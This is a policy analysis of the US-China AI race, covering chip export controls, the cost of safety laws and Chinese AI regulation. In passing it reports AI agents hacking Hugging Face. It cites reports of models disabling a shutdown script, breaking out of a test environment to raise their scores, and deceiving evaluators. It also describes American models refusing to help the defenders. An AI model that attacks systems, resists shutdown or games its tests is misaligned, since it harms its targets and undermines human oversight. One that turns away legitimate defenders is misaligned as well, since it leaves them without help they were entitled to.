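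Chinese developers also train on American chips obtained despite export controls. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary first published in Fortune, says that Chinese companies and the Chinese military now have $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips. This is an allegation, though few people who follow the trade seem to doubt that smuggling is substantial. Jensen Huang told Congress at the start of December that Nvidia had broken no trade laws. One of Nvidia's customers, the Singapore company Megaspeed, had been under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese users. On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods.

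### How much export controls change the ratio

In 2025 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, forecast that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China during 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, but only 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, according to Astral Codex Ten. The institute expected the ratio to fall to about 2 if Washington let Nvidia sell China one of its better chips openly.

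These forecasts count only new compute, while the estimates of a seven- to tenfold lead count each country's total. To compare them, suppose the United States began 2026 with ten times China's compute and doubled its own total during the year. It would end the year with about 15 times China's compute without smuggling, 10 times with smuggling, and a little over 3 times with open sales. The estimates from late 2026 are closest to the smuggling case, perhaps slightly worse for the United States.

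That fits the year's events. Smuggling evidently continued. Washington approved limited exports of the H200, an Nvidia chip better than China's own, but Beijing discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying it, so the forecast for open sales was never properly tested.

In November 2026 the US government tightened its controls on chip exports. It had long restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could legally rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere, such as in Malaysia. According to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issues export rules, the new rule should stop companies from using remote access to get round the shipment limits. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies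 with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. They also need one to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. BIS released the rule on 15 November, days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen, and it took effect on 19 November.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, estimates what could follow in two scenarios. In the first, Trump takes a transactional approach and Chinese companies are allowed to rent compute from the big American cloud companies. In the second, Washington enforces the controls strictly, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The figures compare the compute installed in the United States with all the compute Chinese companies can use.

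| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Strict enforcement roughly doubles the ratio in 2027, when China still makes few advanced chips of its own. By 2030 the ratio depends as much on China's chip production as on American policy. Rhodium Group expects a muddled policy between the two scenarios, because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and keeps changing whose advice it follows.

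Graylin and Rosenwasser think the controls have backfired. They write that the gap between the two countries' models narrowed during three years of tightening, and that the pressure may have pushed China into building a cheaper and more self-sufficient industry. The gap did narrow, but it might have narrowed further if Chinese laboratories had been able to buy all the chips they wanted. Sheehan thinks America's greater capital and compute have helped it regain some of its advantage over the past year. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that the controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Beijing's lack of enthusiasm for the H200 chip suggests that it wants its own chip industry whether or not Washington allows sales.

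### Would an American slowdown slow China too?

The PTI report describes an unattributed analysis that compares the United States to a speedboat and China to a water-skier it tows. In this analysis, when the United States slows down, China does too, because Chinese developers have less to copy. If that is right, the main objection to unilateral restraint, that it gives the rival an advantage, is much weaker.

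The timing of model releases gives the claim some support. American progress sped up in 2026, and a rival working at its own constant pace should have fallen steadily further behind. Instead, the best Chinese models kept arriving two to four months after their American equivalents. Copying would produce that steady gap, but so would both countries drawing on the same published research and buying more chips every year. Kimi's October result fits the claim less well. A laboratory that only copied would struggle to outscore three of the four leading American models, so Moonshot must have contributed a good deal itself.

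Copying American work can keep the gap between the two countries from growing indefinitely. Suppose American laboratories complete one unit of progress a month, and Chinese laboratories could complete 0.4 units without outside help. Copying adds to the Chinese pace, and it adds more when the gap is wide because there is more to learn. If it adds 0.15 units a month for every unit of the gap, the gap settles at 4 units, where copying adds 0.6 units a month and both countries progress at the same speed.

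Suppose the Americans now halve their pace to 0.5 units a month. The Chinese don't slow at once, since they still have 4 units of American work to learn from. As they use it up, they gradually slow to 0.5 units a month too, but by then the gap has shrunk from 4 units to about 0.7. The claim is therefore correct about speed but misleading about the lead, because the American lead, counted in months, would survive a slowdown intact only if China made no progress of its own. Nobody who has looked at China's laboratories believes that. If the Americans slowed below 0.4, the Chinese would overtake them and continue at their own pace.

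How much a slowdown would shrink the lead depends on how fast China would progress unaided, which nobody has measured well, and on what American companies slow down. If they kept up their research but released fewer models, Chinese developers would have less to distil and the lead might even grow. If they cut back research but kept selling their best models, Chinese developers could still copy what those companies had already learned.

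Better security has a similar double effect. Dario Amodei wants both a slower frontier and a crackdown on distillation. Less copying would give the United States a longer lead, so it could slow down for longer without falling behind. But it would also weaken the link that makes China slow down when America does. If copying were blocked completely, Chinese laboratories would progress at their own pace whatever the Americans did.

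The claim will weaken further if Chinese models become good enough to do much of the research themselves. Chinese developers would then rely less on American examples and more on running many copies of their own models, which mainly requires chips.

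## What do safety rules cost the country that adopts them?

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and the European Union probably cost a leading developer one or two percent of its training spending. A cost that size would shorten the American lead by days. But the estimate is informal and may leave out any delay from extra procedures. These laws are all light, and a pacing rule would cost far more.

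### What the laws require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its full duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it tests its models for catastrophic risks, what it does when it finds one, and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, and send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of the risks from models it uses in-house every three months.

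The leading laboratories were already doing most of this. The legislature noted in the act that the major developers publish such frameworks voluntarily. A developer can also meet the reporting duty through its system card, the technical document that laboratories usually release alongside a new model. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point.

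New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it copies many of California's definitions and duties, as Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). But it gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois has gone further than either state by requiring outside audits, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. Legislators in California and New York had considered requiring them but dropped the idea.

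The EU's AI Act reaches more models because its strictest duties for general-purpose models start at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers above that line must evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now inspect models, restrict access to the European market and fine developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks after gaining these powers, the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

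| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, largest general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for full duties | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Same as California | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the AI Office |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days depending on severity, under a voluntary code |
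| Outside evaluators | Optional | Optional | Expected under the code, with exceptions |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | In force, with fines possible since August |

Fines in California and Europe differ much more than the duties do. JD Supra reports that California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which would hardly trouble a company with revenue of $50 billion. The same company could be fined $1.5 billion in Europe, so its lawyers will probably want to check every European filing before submitting it.

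### What Europe postponed

In 2026 the EU delayed a different part of the AI Act, the rules for "high-risk" systems, which cover AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, education, credit decisions and policing. The Digital Omnibus amendment moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It has been in force since 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Makers of products that contain AI, such as medical devices and toys, have until 2 August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, according to National Law Review.

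The delay is therefore weak evidence that rules for frontier developers cost too much. European governments may not have been ready to enforce the high-risk rules. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point, a step due the previous August, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

### What Congress might change

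American developers now face three state laws with different deadlines and different agencies. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard, which would spare them three separate compliance programmes. Congress could also replace the state laws with a federal one. A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

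A Senate draft from September would override state laws too, but it would let Washington block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). This power could make the law much more burdensome, because a developer that needs permission has to wait as long as the agency takes, and the agency may be small. The EU's model evaluation unit had 36 people when its new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*) think this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but they do not expect it to end the patchwork of state laws.

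### An estimate of 1 or 2 percent

In 2025 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimated the cost of SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar federal proposal, starting with safety testing. Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already test public models for dangerous abilities, and he guessed that they spend about $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a company's tests because companies pay higher salaries. He expected OpenAI to spend between $25 billion and $75 billion on training GPT-6, so testing would add at most 0.1% to that cost.

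People who worked in AI laboratories told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay. They suggested a total of 1 percent of training costs. He added perhaps another 1 percent for independent audits and a way to check where chips are, which he expected safety advocates to ask for next. If American developers can train a model with ten times as much compute as China's best, and the rules use up 2 percent of their budget, the advantage falls to about 9.8 to 1.

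Alexander estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute equals one to two years. If every doubling of compute equals the same number of months, a 2 percent loss would set a country back roughly three to six days. If he is wrong by a factor of ten and the rules cause a 20 percent loss, the delay would be roughly one to two months, which would matter a good deal when the best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind.

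He could be wrong by that much. The 1 percent figure comes from a few conversations, and the $25 billion was a forecast for a single very expensive model. For a $1 billion training run, the same $25 million of testing would add 2.5 percent to the cost, not counting delay. Fixed duties take up a larger share of a smaller developer's budget, which is presumably why the American laws exempt companies below the revenue threshold from most of them.

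### Does compliance slow the whole laboratory?

Rohit Krishnan accepts 1 or 2 percent as a reasonable insider's figure for the extra cost, but argues in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* that no organisation can keep compliance separate from the rest of its work. Evaluators need engineers' time, and engineers may have to wait for approval before they try the next idea, which Krishnan calls "coordination friction". He gives the example of Facebook, where about 2,000 of some 80,000 employees work in the legal department. They make up 2.5 percent of the staff, but he thinks they slow the business by much more than 2.5 percent. He also suspects that the talented young researchers labs compete for would rather work somewhere with less compliance.

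Alexander replied in the comments on Strange Loop Canon that his figure already included friction. He had multiplied the bare cost of testing by ten to cover complexity, staff and delay, so adding friction again would count it twice. Krishnan answered that Alexander was treating friction as a tax, while Krishnan saw it as "a structural limit on velocity".

Alexander is right about the double counting, but Krishnan's distinction still matters. A tax takes the same share of every training run, so the leader's advantage shrinks slightly and then holds steady, whereas a laboratory that works more slowly loses ground every month. A laboratory that is 2 percent slower loses about a week a year, and one that is 10 percent slower loses more than five. At 10 percent, a three-month lead would disappear in about two and a half years if the follower kept up its own pace. The loss would be worse if AI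 had begun to speed up research, since each week would then contain more progress. We can't tell from the Facebook example which of these numbers is realistic, because nobody knows how fast Facebook would move without its lawyers, or how much trouble it would get into.

One of Krishnan's readers, who knows many AI researchers, disagreed with him about talent. In this reader's experience, most of these researchers want to build advanced AI with some care, and many have moved to Anthropic for that reason. The reader added that compliance for frontier models is mostly designing and running tests, work that is close to applied research and that people are generally happy to do.

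Better data could settle much of this. It would help to know how long laboratories took to release a finished model before and after January 2026, how many hours their researchers spend on compliance, and how often experiments wait for approval. Comparing these laboratories with developers just below the $500 million threshold would help more, although few companies that small can afford to train a frontier model.

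Eleven months after SB 53 took effect, no developer appears to have published such data, or even a figure for what the law has cost it. The little indirect evidence available favours Alexander. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on how California should implement SB 53, describes striking advances in AI in the year since the law passed. If the law had seriously slowed American laboratories, the effect should have been visible by now, though a small slowdown could easily go unnoticed amid such fast progress. The experience with SB 53 is also of little use in predicting the effects of compulsory audits or billion-dollar fines.

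Krishnan also worries that rules accumulate. He points to finance after the 2008 crisis and aviation after the September 11 attacks, where sensible precautions created an apparatus that kept growing. Alexander concedes that activists usually start with small requests and move on to larger ones. SB 53 contains a modest safeguard. From January 2027, a state department must recommend every year whether to change the law's definitions of who and what it covers, but those recommendations could widen the law as easily as narrow it.

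They also disagree about the benefits of safety rules. Alexander thinks the rules are useless or slightly harmful in most possible futures but prevent a catastrophe in a few, so giving them up for a 1 or 2 percent gain in speed is a bad bet. Krishnan doubts that the specific rules now proposed would do much to prevent a catastrophe.

### Larger figures from other laws

Opponents of regulation can cite much bigger numbers. According to *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China*, by the Washington think tank ITIF, Meta devoted 590,000 engineering hours to complying with the EU's Digital Markets Act, equal to a year's work by 355 full-time engineers. ITIF presents this as part of a pattern that weakens American AI companies. But the Digital Markets Act is a competition law for the largest online platforms and does not require testing AI models for catastrophic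 risks. The figure shows that complying with a European law can take a great deal of engineering time, but not how much an AI safety law would take.

If an AI law took that much work, and each engineer cost $500,000 a year, the 355 engineers would cost about $180 million a year. That is seven times Alexander's allowance for testing, but less than 1 percent of a $25 billion training run, so his figure of 1 percent would roughly cover it. Krishnan could fairly reply that losing 355 good engineers can delay a project more than their salaries suggest.

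ITIF's other figures also concern privacy and competition law. It calculates that American companies have paid 83 percent of all fines under the EU's data protection regulation, and in 2024 the EU took $6.7 billion from American technology companies. The Digital Markets Act applies to five American companies and only one Chinese service, so ITIF has a point that this law burdens American companies more. The AI Act is less lopsided. As Gao notes, it applies to companies outside the EU that sell AI systems there, so a Chinese developer with a large enough model has the same duties in Europe as an American one. American companies have to follow European rules in Europe whatever Congress decides, so these costs are a poor argument against an American law.

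Rules for AI users could help China more than rules for AI developers. Alexander's example is a 2024 Colorado act that requires schools, hospitals and businesses that make decisions with AI to assess the system for discrimination every year, tell the people affected and let them appeal. A frontier developer can absorb a fixed cost, but a small business may decide not to use AI at all, and training budgets don't reflect that loss. China competes hardest in applying AI, so slower adoption in the United States would give it an opportunity where it is already strong. Europe's postponed high-risk rules also target particular uses of AI, so they carry more of this danger than the duties for frontier models do.

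### When American models refused to help

The clearest case of a guardrail helping a Chinese product came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. When Hugging Face's defenders asked closed American models for help, the models refused, so the defenders used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Safeguards against hacking presumably caused the refusals. A defender investigating an attack may ask much the same questions as a criminal planning one, and a model has little way to distinguish the two.

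The refusals hindered the victim of an attack when it most needed help, and they gave a security team a good reason to keep a Chinese model ready for next time. American companies lost a customer, but their research did not slow. No law required these safeguards, which the companies had chosen themselves, so repealing SB 53 would not have made the models more helpful.

SB 53 could still make this problem slightly harder to fix, because it obliges a large developer to follow its own published framework. If the framework promises strict refusals, the developer has to change the document before relaxing them for defenders and, if the change is material, publish a justification within 30 days. Developers could avoid most of the trouble by checking the identity of security teams in advance and giving them a less restricted model, although somebody would have to run those checks and a few attackers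 might get through. A capable American open-weight model would also have met defenders' needs without sending anyone to a Chinese competitor.

The same attack exposed a gap in SB 53, which did not cover it, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This is largely because most categories in the statute's definition of a critical safety incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and the attack did little damage. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called the omission a mistake. His earlier and much stricter bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. European officials did no better. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's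 blog post, according to Gao.

### What the country might gain

A safety rule could also help the leading country stay ahead, most directly by improving the protection of model weights. Alexander calls SB 53 the strictest existing AI cybersecurity regulation because it makes developers say how they secure unreleased weights. Krishnan replies that laboratories already guard files worth billions of dollars, and that Chinese progress does not seem to depend on stealing them. But when a company's weights are stolen, the country also loses some of its lead. Because the company bears only part of the damage, it may spend less on security than would be best for the country.

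Even a small reduction in the risk of theft could make up for the time Alexander estimates is lost to the rules. If stealing the best American model would erase a three-month lead, a rule that cut the chance of such a theft by five percentage points would save about four and a half days on average. That roughly matches the three to six days he estimates the country would lose. SB 53 may not reduce the risk even that much, because it requires developers to describe their security and live up to the description, but sets no minimum standard.

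Alexander sees a similar benefit in chip tracking, which would make smuggling easier to detect. The earlier estimates of how much compute China gets through smuggling are so large that even a partly effective system could be worth more than the 1 percent he allows for tracking and audits combined. However, this benefit depends on location checks working, and one of Krishnan's readers considers them deeply impractical.

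The argument that safety rules win customers' trust is plausible but poorly supported. CSIS suggests that a national law could raise confidence in American AI abroad, and Krishnan himself accepts that cars with seat belts outsell cars without them. A hospital or a bank may well prefer a supplier whose test results it can read. But many customers have recently chosen Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap and nobody can withdraw them, which suggests that price and control often matter more than a safety report.

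Light rules might also prevent harsher ones. Alexander compares a future AI accident to the attacks of September 2001, after which governments made aviation security far stricter. Events in the summer of 2026 gave this idea some support. Within two months of an attack that hurt nobody, company heads were asking for a slowdown and Senate negotiators wanted the power to block models, although some of the negotiators may have wanted it already. SB 53 had been in force for half a year by then and did not prevent the attack, so it is hard to credit the law with much protection so far.

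The June restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which CSIS describes as a ban on access for anyone but US citizens, better illustrate what can happen without a suitable law. A law with agreed tests and a fixed timetable might have addressed the government's concern before release. Even a 30-day wait would have been easier for customers to plan around than the sudden loss of a model they were already using.

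## Does China restrain its own AI, and would it answer American restraint?

China regulates its AI companies more tightly than talk of an AI race suggests, but mainly to control what the public can read and watch. Its measures against catastrophic risk are mostly non-binding guidance and company promises. No Chinese law limits how fast a developer may advance, and there is little evidence on whether Beijing would adopt such a limit if Washington did.

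### What a company must do before release

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, enforces most of the binding rules, which have accumulated since 2021.

| Year | Subject of the rules | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Algorithms that recommend content or manage workers | Register the algorithm, offer a mode for minors, protect the workers |
| 2022 | "Deep synthesis", such as realistic fake video and speech | Label the synthetic content |
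| 2023 | Generative AI offered to the public | Pass a security assessment and file the model before release, and answer for its outputs and training data |
| 2025 | All AI-generated content | Label it, from September |
| 2026 | AI companions | Offer no virtual partners to minors |

The 2023 rules matter most for frontier developers. A 2024 technical standard sets out how companies should test a model before they file it. They need a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of the questions they draw from it. The first group of risks is content that violates "core socialist values". According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, more than 700 models had completed the filing by the end of 2025, or about 25 a month, and each product must display its filing number.

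CAC can fine a company, suspend its service or blacklist it. In 2026 it penalised several apps, including the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI, for breaking the labelling rules (Mills, 2026, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*).

China's 2023 rules, which require a review before public release, are in one respect stricter than California's SB 53, which lets developers release a model without anyone's approval. Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that a country can review models before release and still have a fast-moving industry. Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of American ones, which supports that conclusion. But the 2023 rules cover only services offered to the public. A company can train a model and use it in its own laboratory without filing anything, so the review can delay sales but not research. SB 53, by contrast, also covers models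 used in-house.

CAC has also softened rules that would have held Chinese companies back. Its first draft of the 2023 rules would have required all training data to comply with the government's information controls. The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* estimates that this would have set Chinese developers back by months, because their early models had learned from foreign internet sources containing material that China censors. The draft never took effect in that form. For the 2026 rules on AI companions, officials dropped the requirements that industry would have found hardest to meet, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that tests models and tracks Chinese policy on AI safety.

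Between those two episodes, the CAC issued relatively little binding law. It preferred to work through technical standards, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a passage on AI but no binding duties for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

China may regulate AI further. In October 2026 two ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, which would ban the export of tools that generate malicious code and restrict the export of those that find security holes (EconoTimes, *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public*, 2026). In November the state's economic planners announced laws on data, computing power and algorithms, along with safety standards covering development through deployment, according to AiSeek's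 *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026). The planners gave no text or dates. If the standards become compulsory, they could cover work in the laboratory, which the 2023 rules do not.

### Political control and catastrophic risk

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese official who praises AI *anquan* may mean protection from a runaway system, a data leak or a rumour about a Party leader. Lee (2026) argues in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that Americans debate safety and speed, while the main debate in China is over control and speed. Her best evidence is an essay that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published in September 2026. Chen listed six categories of AI risk, beginning with hostile forces that use fake video and automated accounts to divide society. He warned that a convincing fabrication about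 a senior leader could set off unrest. He recommended stronger Party leadership, tighter control of online information and more home-grown technology, but did not recommend slowing AI development.

China Media Project's *How China sees AI safety* (2025) goes further and calls key parts of the official approach "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". Political filtering does little to reduce catastrophic risk. A chatbot that refuses to discuss the 1989 protests may still help someone break into a hospital's network. But CAC already has a register of models, a testing routine and the power to suspend a service, so if the government wanted to screen models for help with bioweapons, it could add questions about them to its tests.

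China has many provisions of this kind in non-binding standards but almost none so far in binding law. The fullest example is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, wrote the framework with research institutes and companies under CAC's guidance and released it on 14 September, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

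Much of the framework resembles Dario Amodei's case for a slowdown. TC260 writes that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction move beyond human control. Its list of risks includes models that acquire permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive their evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. It cites reports that some models disabled a shutdown script and that others broke out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores. It also calls for research into shared norms on catastrophic risk.

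But TC260 does not propose slower development. It gives development and security equal weight in one sentence of its principles, then calls innovation the first priority in the same sentence. Mills treats the framework as a mandate, which is probably too strong. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) said the previous version was not binding, though it could preview future standards and possibly regulations.

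Other official bodies seem less worried about losing control of AI. In late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #24*). A government safety benchmark under development in July 2026 dealt with data leaks and false answers (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). Official warnings about OpenClaw, a popular program that lets an AI agent run a user's computer, also focused on practical problems. The Ministry of State Security published advice called the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #26*). The ministry's main worry was that the agent could spread misinformation.

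Safety practices vary among Chinese companies. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, though others later joined a domestic pledge, Lee writes. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has published a framework with "yellow lines" and "red lines" for dangerous abilities. More recent headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* mention a new safety department at ByteDance and a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Concordia also counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025 (EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026)). These counts don't show whether any laboratory changed its practices.

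### What the laboratories publish about their tests

American laboratories publish much more about their safety testing than Chinese ones do, in system cards and the risk summaries that SB 53 requires. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but does not publish the results, according to Lee.

Part of the difference comes from who receives the information. A Chinese developer sends its security assessment to the regulator, which has little reason to show it to foreigners. Chinese laboratories may therefore do more testing than outsiders can confirm. They also have a strong incentive to concentrate on the wrong tests, because a developer's most immediate worry, Lee observes, is a violation involving politically sensitive content, which can jeopardise its future business. Testing for a dangerous ability that might matter in two years is easy to put off.

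A few outsiders partly fill the gap. The state-affiliated institute CAICT invites companies to register for safety assessments, according to the newsletter ChinAI. Concordia reported that most coding models in earlier state-affiliated tests lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for hacking. American and British government evaluators jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found it roughly equal to American frontier models from about six months earlier, according to Lawfare. Anyone with the hardware can examine an open-weight model in this way, so Chinese developers are in one sense more open to inspection than American companies that keep their weights private. But an evaluator who downloads a finished model learns little about what happened during training or about stronger models the company has not released.

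Concordia runs a risk monitor for frontier models. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold.

### What Moonshot gave up with Kimi K3.1 Pro

The clearest Chinese case of voluntary restraint came in late October 2026, when Moonshot said it had reduced the hacking ability of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro (AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026)). The company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. That was still well above the previous model's 33 percent.

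So Moonshot gave up 9.5 points, about a sixth of the improvement it would otherwise have made. The change did no obvious damage elsewhere, since the same model outscored three American flagships on a general index that month. If that is typical, a developer can hold back on one dangerous skill without falling behind in general. The benefit was modest too. A model that scores 81 percent is still far better at hacking than its predecessor, and Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so anyone with suitable data and enough compute can try to train the missing skill back in. That takes more work than removing refusals, the usual weak point of open-weight models. Defenders like Hugging Face's security team, which had relied on a Chinese open-weight model that summer, also lose some useful capability.

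It is also unclear how voluntary the restraint was. The two ministries had published their proposed ban on exporting malicious-code tools by 22 October, two days before Moonshot's announcement. Judging only from the timing, the company may have wanted to keep the new controls from applying to its weights, or to please the officials drafting them. Moonshot also had commercial reasons to avoid becoming criminals' preferred brand.

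### Is Beijing racing to build the most powerful AI?

The best evidence that China isn't racing to build the most capable AI, or at least isn't putting that above every other goal, is its handling of the Nvidia H200. Beijing steered its laboratories away from the chip because it wanted them to buy Chinese ones, even though the H200 was better than anything they could get at home. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that a country racing to maximise its models' capability "does not refuse the better chip".

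The laboratories would probably have bought the chips. Lawfare reports that almost every AI researcher its writers met in China complained of too little compute, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called access to chips his biggest obstacle. The state overrode them in favour of its chip industry. A government that expected AI to decide the balance of power by 2028 would have bought every good chip on offer and worried about self-sufficiency later. One that expected a contest lasting decades might well refuse, since Washington could cut off the supply at any time. The refusal is therefore good evidence that China's government does not expect AI to settle the balance of power within a few years, but it may still expect a long contest.

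Lee says the government's "AI+" policy also aims for use of intelligent devices and AI agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Local officials can meet those targets with second-best models. The agencies responsible for industry push for fast adoption, and Lee thinks they and the security services have far more power than the researchers who study frontier risks.

But several people who run Chinese laboratories say openly that they want to build AI at or beyond human level. Liang has said that he believes in superintelligence, and Eddie Wu, Alibaba's co-founder and chief executive, told a company conference in September 2025 that human-level AI was only a step towards superintelligence. The state holds stakes in leading AI companies and directs where they build data centres. The Carnegie Endowment's (2025) study of China's counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes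 describes heavy investment and a push for self-sufficiency at every level, from chips to applications. According to a Reuters report relayed in China AI Dispatch's *The silicon curtain*, officials have discussed treating leaks of Chinese AI technology as national security offences and limiting who may fund AI start-ups, which suggests that they consider the technology strategically important. Public military doctrine has called for "intelligentised" warfare for years, and Lee finds little sign in it of arguments for restraint.

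Rohit Krishnan, writing in Strange Loop Canon, adds that Beijing's stated priorities may be strategic communication. A government quietly pursuing superintelligence would have good reason to talk about factories and hospitals instead. Krishnan also points to the Party's record of moving capital quickly, often to excess, once it sees an opportunity, so even a sincere lack of interest in superintelligence might not last.

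The first of these arguments is hard to test, because almost any statement fits it. But the H200 decision was an action that required a sacrifice, so it is hard to explain as a pose. Krishnan's other point is stronger, because the news that AI has begun to speed up its own development could change minds in Beijing. For now, the shortage of chips would limit how fast China could accelerate, whatever its leaders decided. If the United States slowed down, it would therefore not face a rival already moving at full speed, but it could give China a reason to speed up later.

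### What Chinese officials say about restraint

Nobody has tested whether China would answer American restraint, because Washington has never adopted a pacing rule or offered to. The most direct evidence is statements by Chinese officials, who have expressed both support for safety and hostility to a slowdown.

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called on countries to encourage openness in AI and to ensure "security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reads this as a standard Party pairing, in which leaders admit that development and security can conflict but insist on having both. Webster thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two for open-weight models. Chinese state media, like the foreign ministry, dismissed the slowdown that American company heads proposed that September, calling it a "Cold War playbook".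 Two weeks later the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, did not offer to slow down, but he called talks with Washington an "important pathway", said he was ready to continue them, and asked for a relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity" (The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026)).

Lee reports that before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. Trump had an interest in saying so, but nothing Xi has said publicly contradicts him on the pace of development.

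Resistance to a slowdown makes sense for a country that is behind. Some Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic about the talks, according to Concordia, but a freeze proposed by the leader can easily look like a way to stay ahead. Amodei's plan must have strengthened that impression, because it would slow development only as far as the American lead allowed and came with a crackdown on distillation. Chinese researchers who already feel short of compute would give up their chance to catch up, while the United States kept several times as many chips. An offer that let the gap close or relaxed some controls might get a different answer, although no Chinese official appears to have said so publicly.

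### Do calls for cooperation serve to loosen chip controls?

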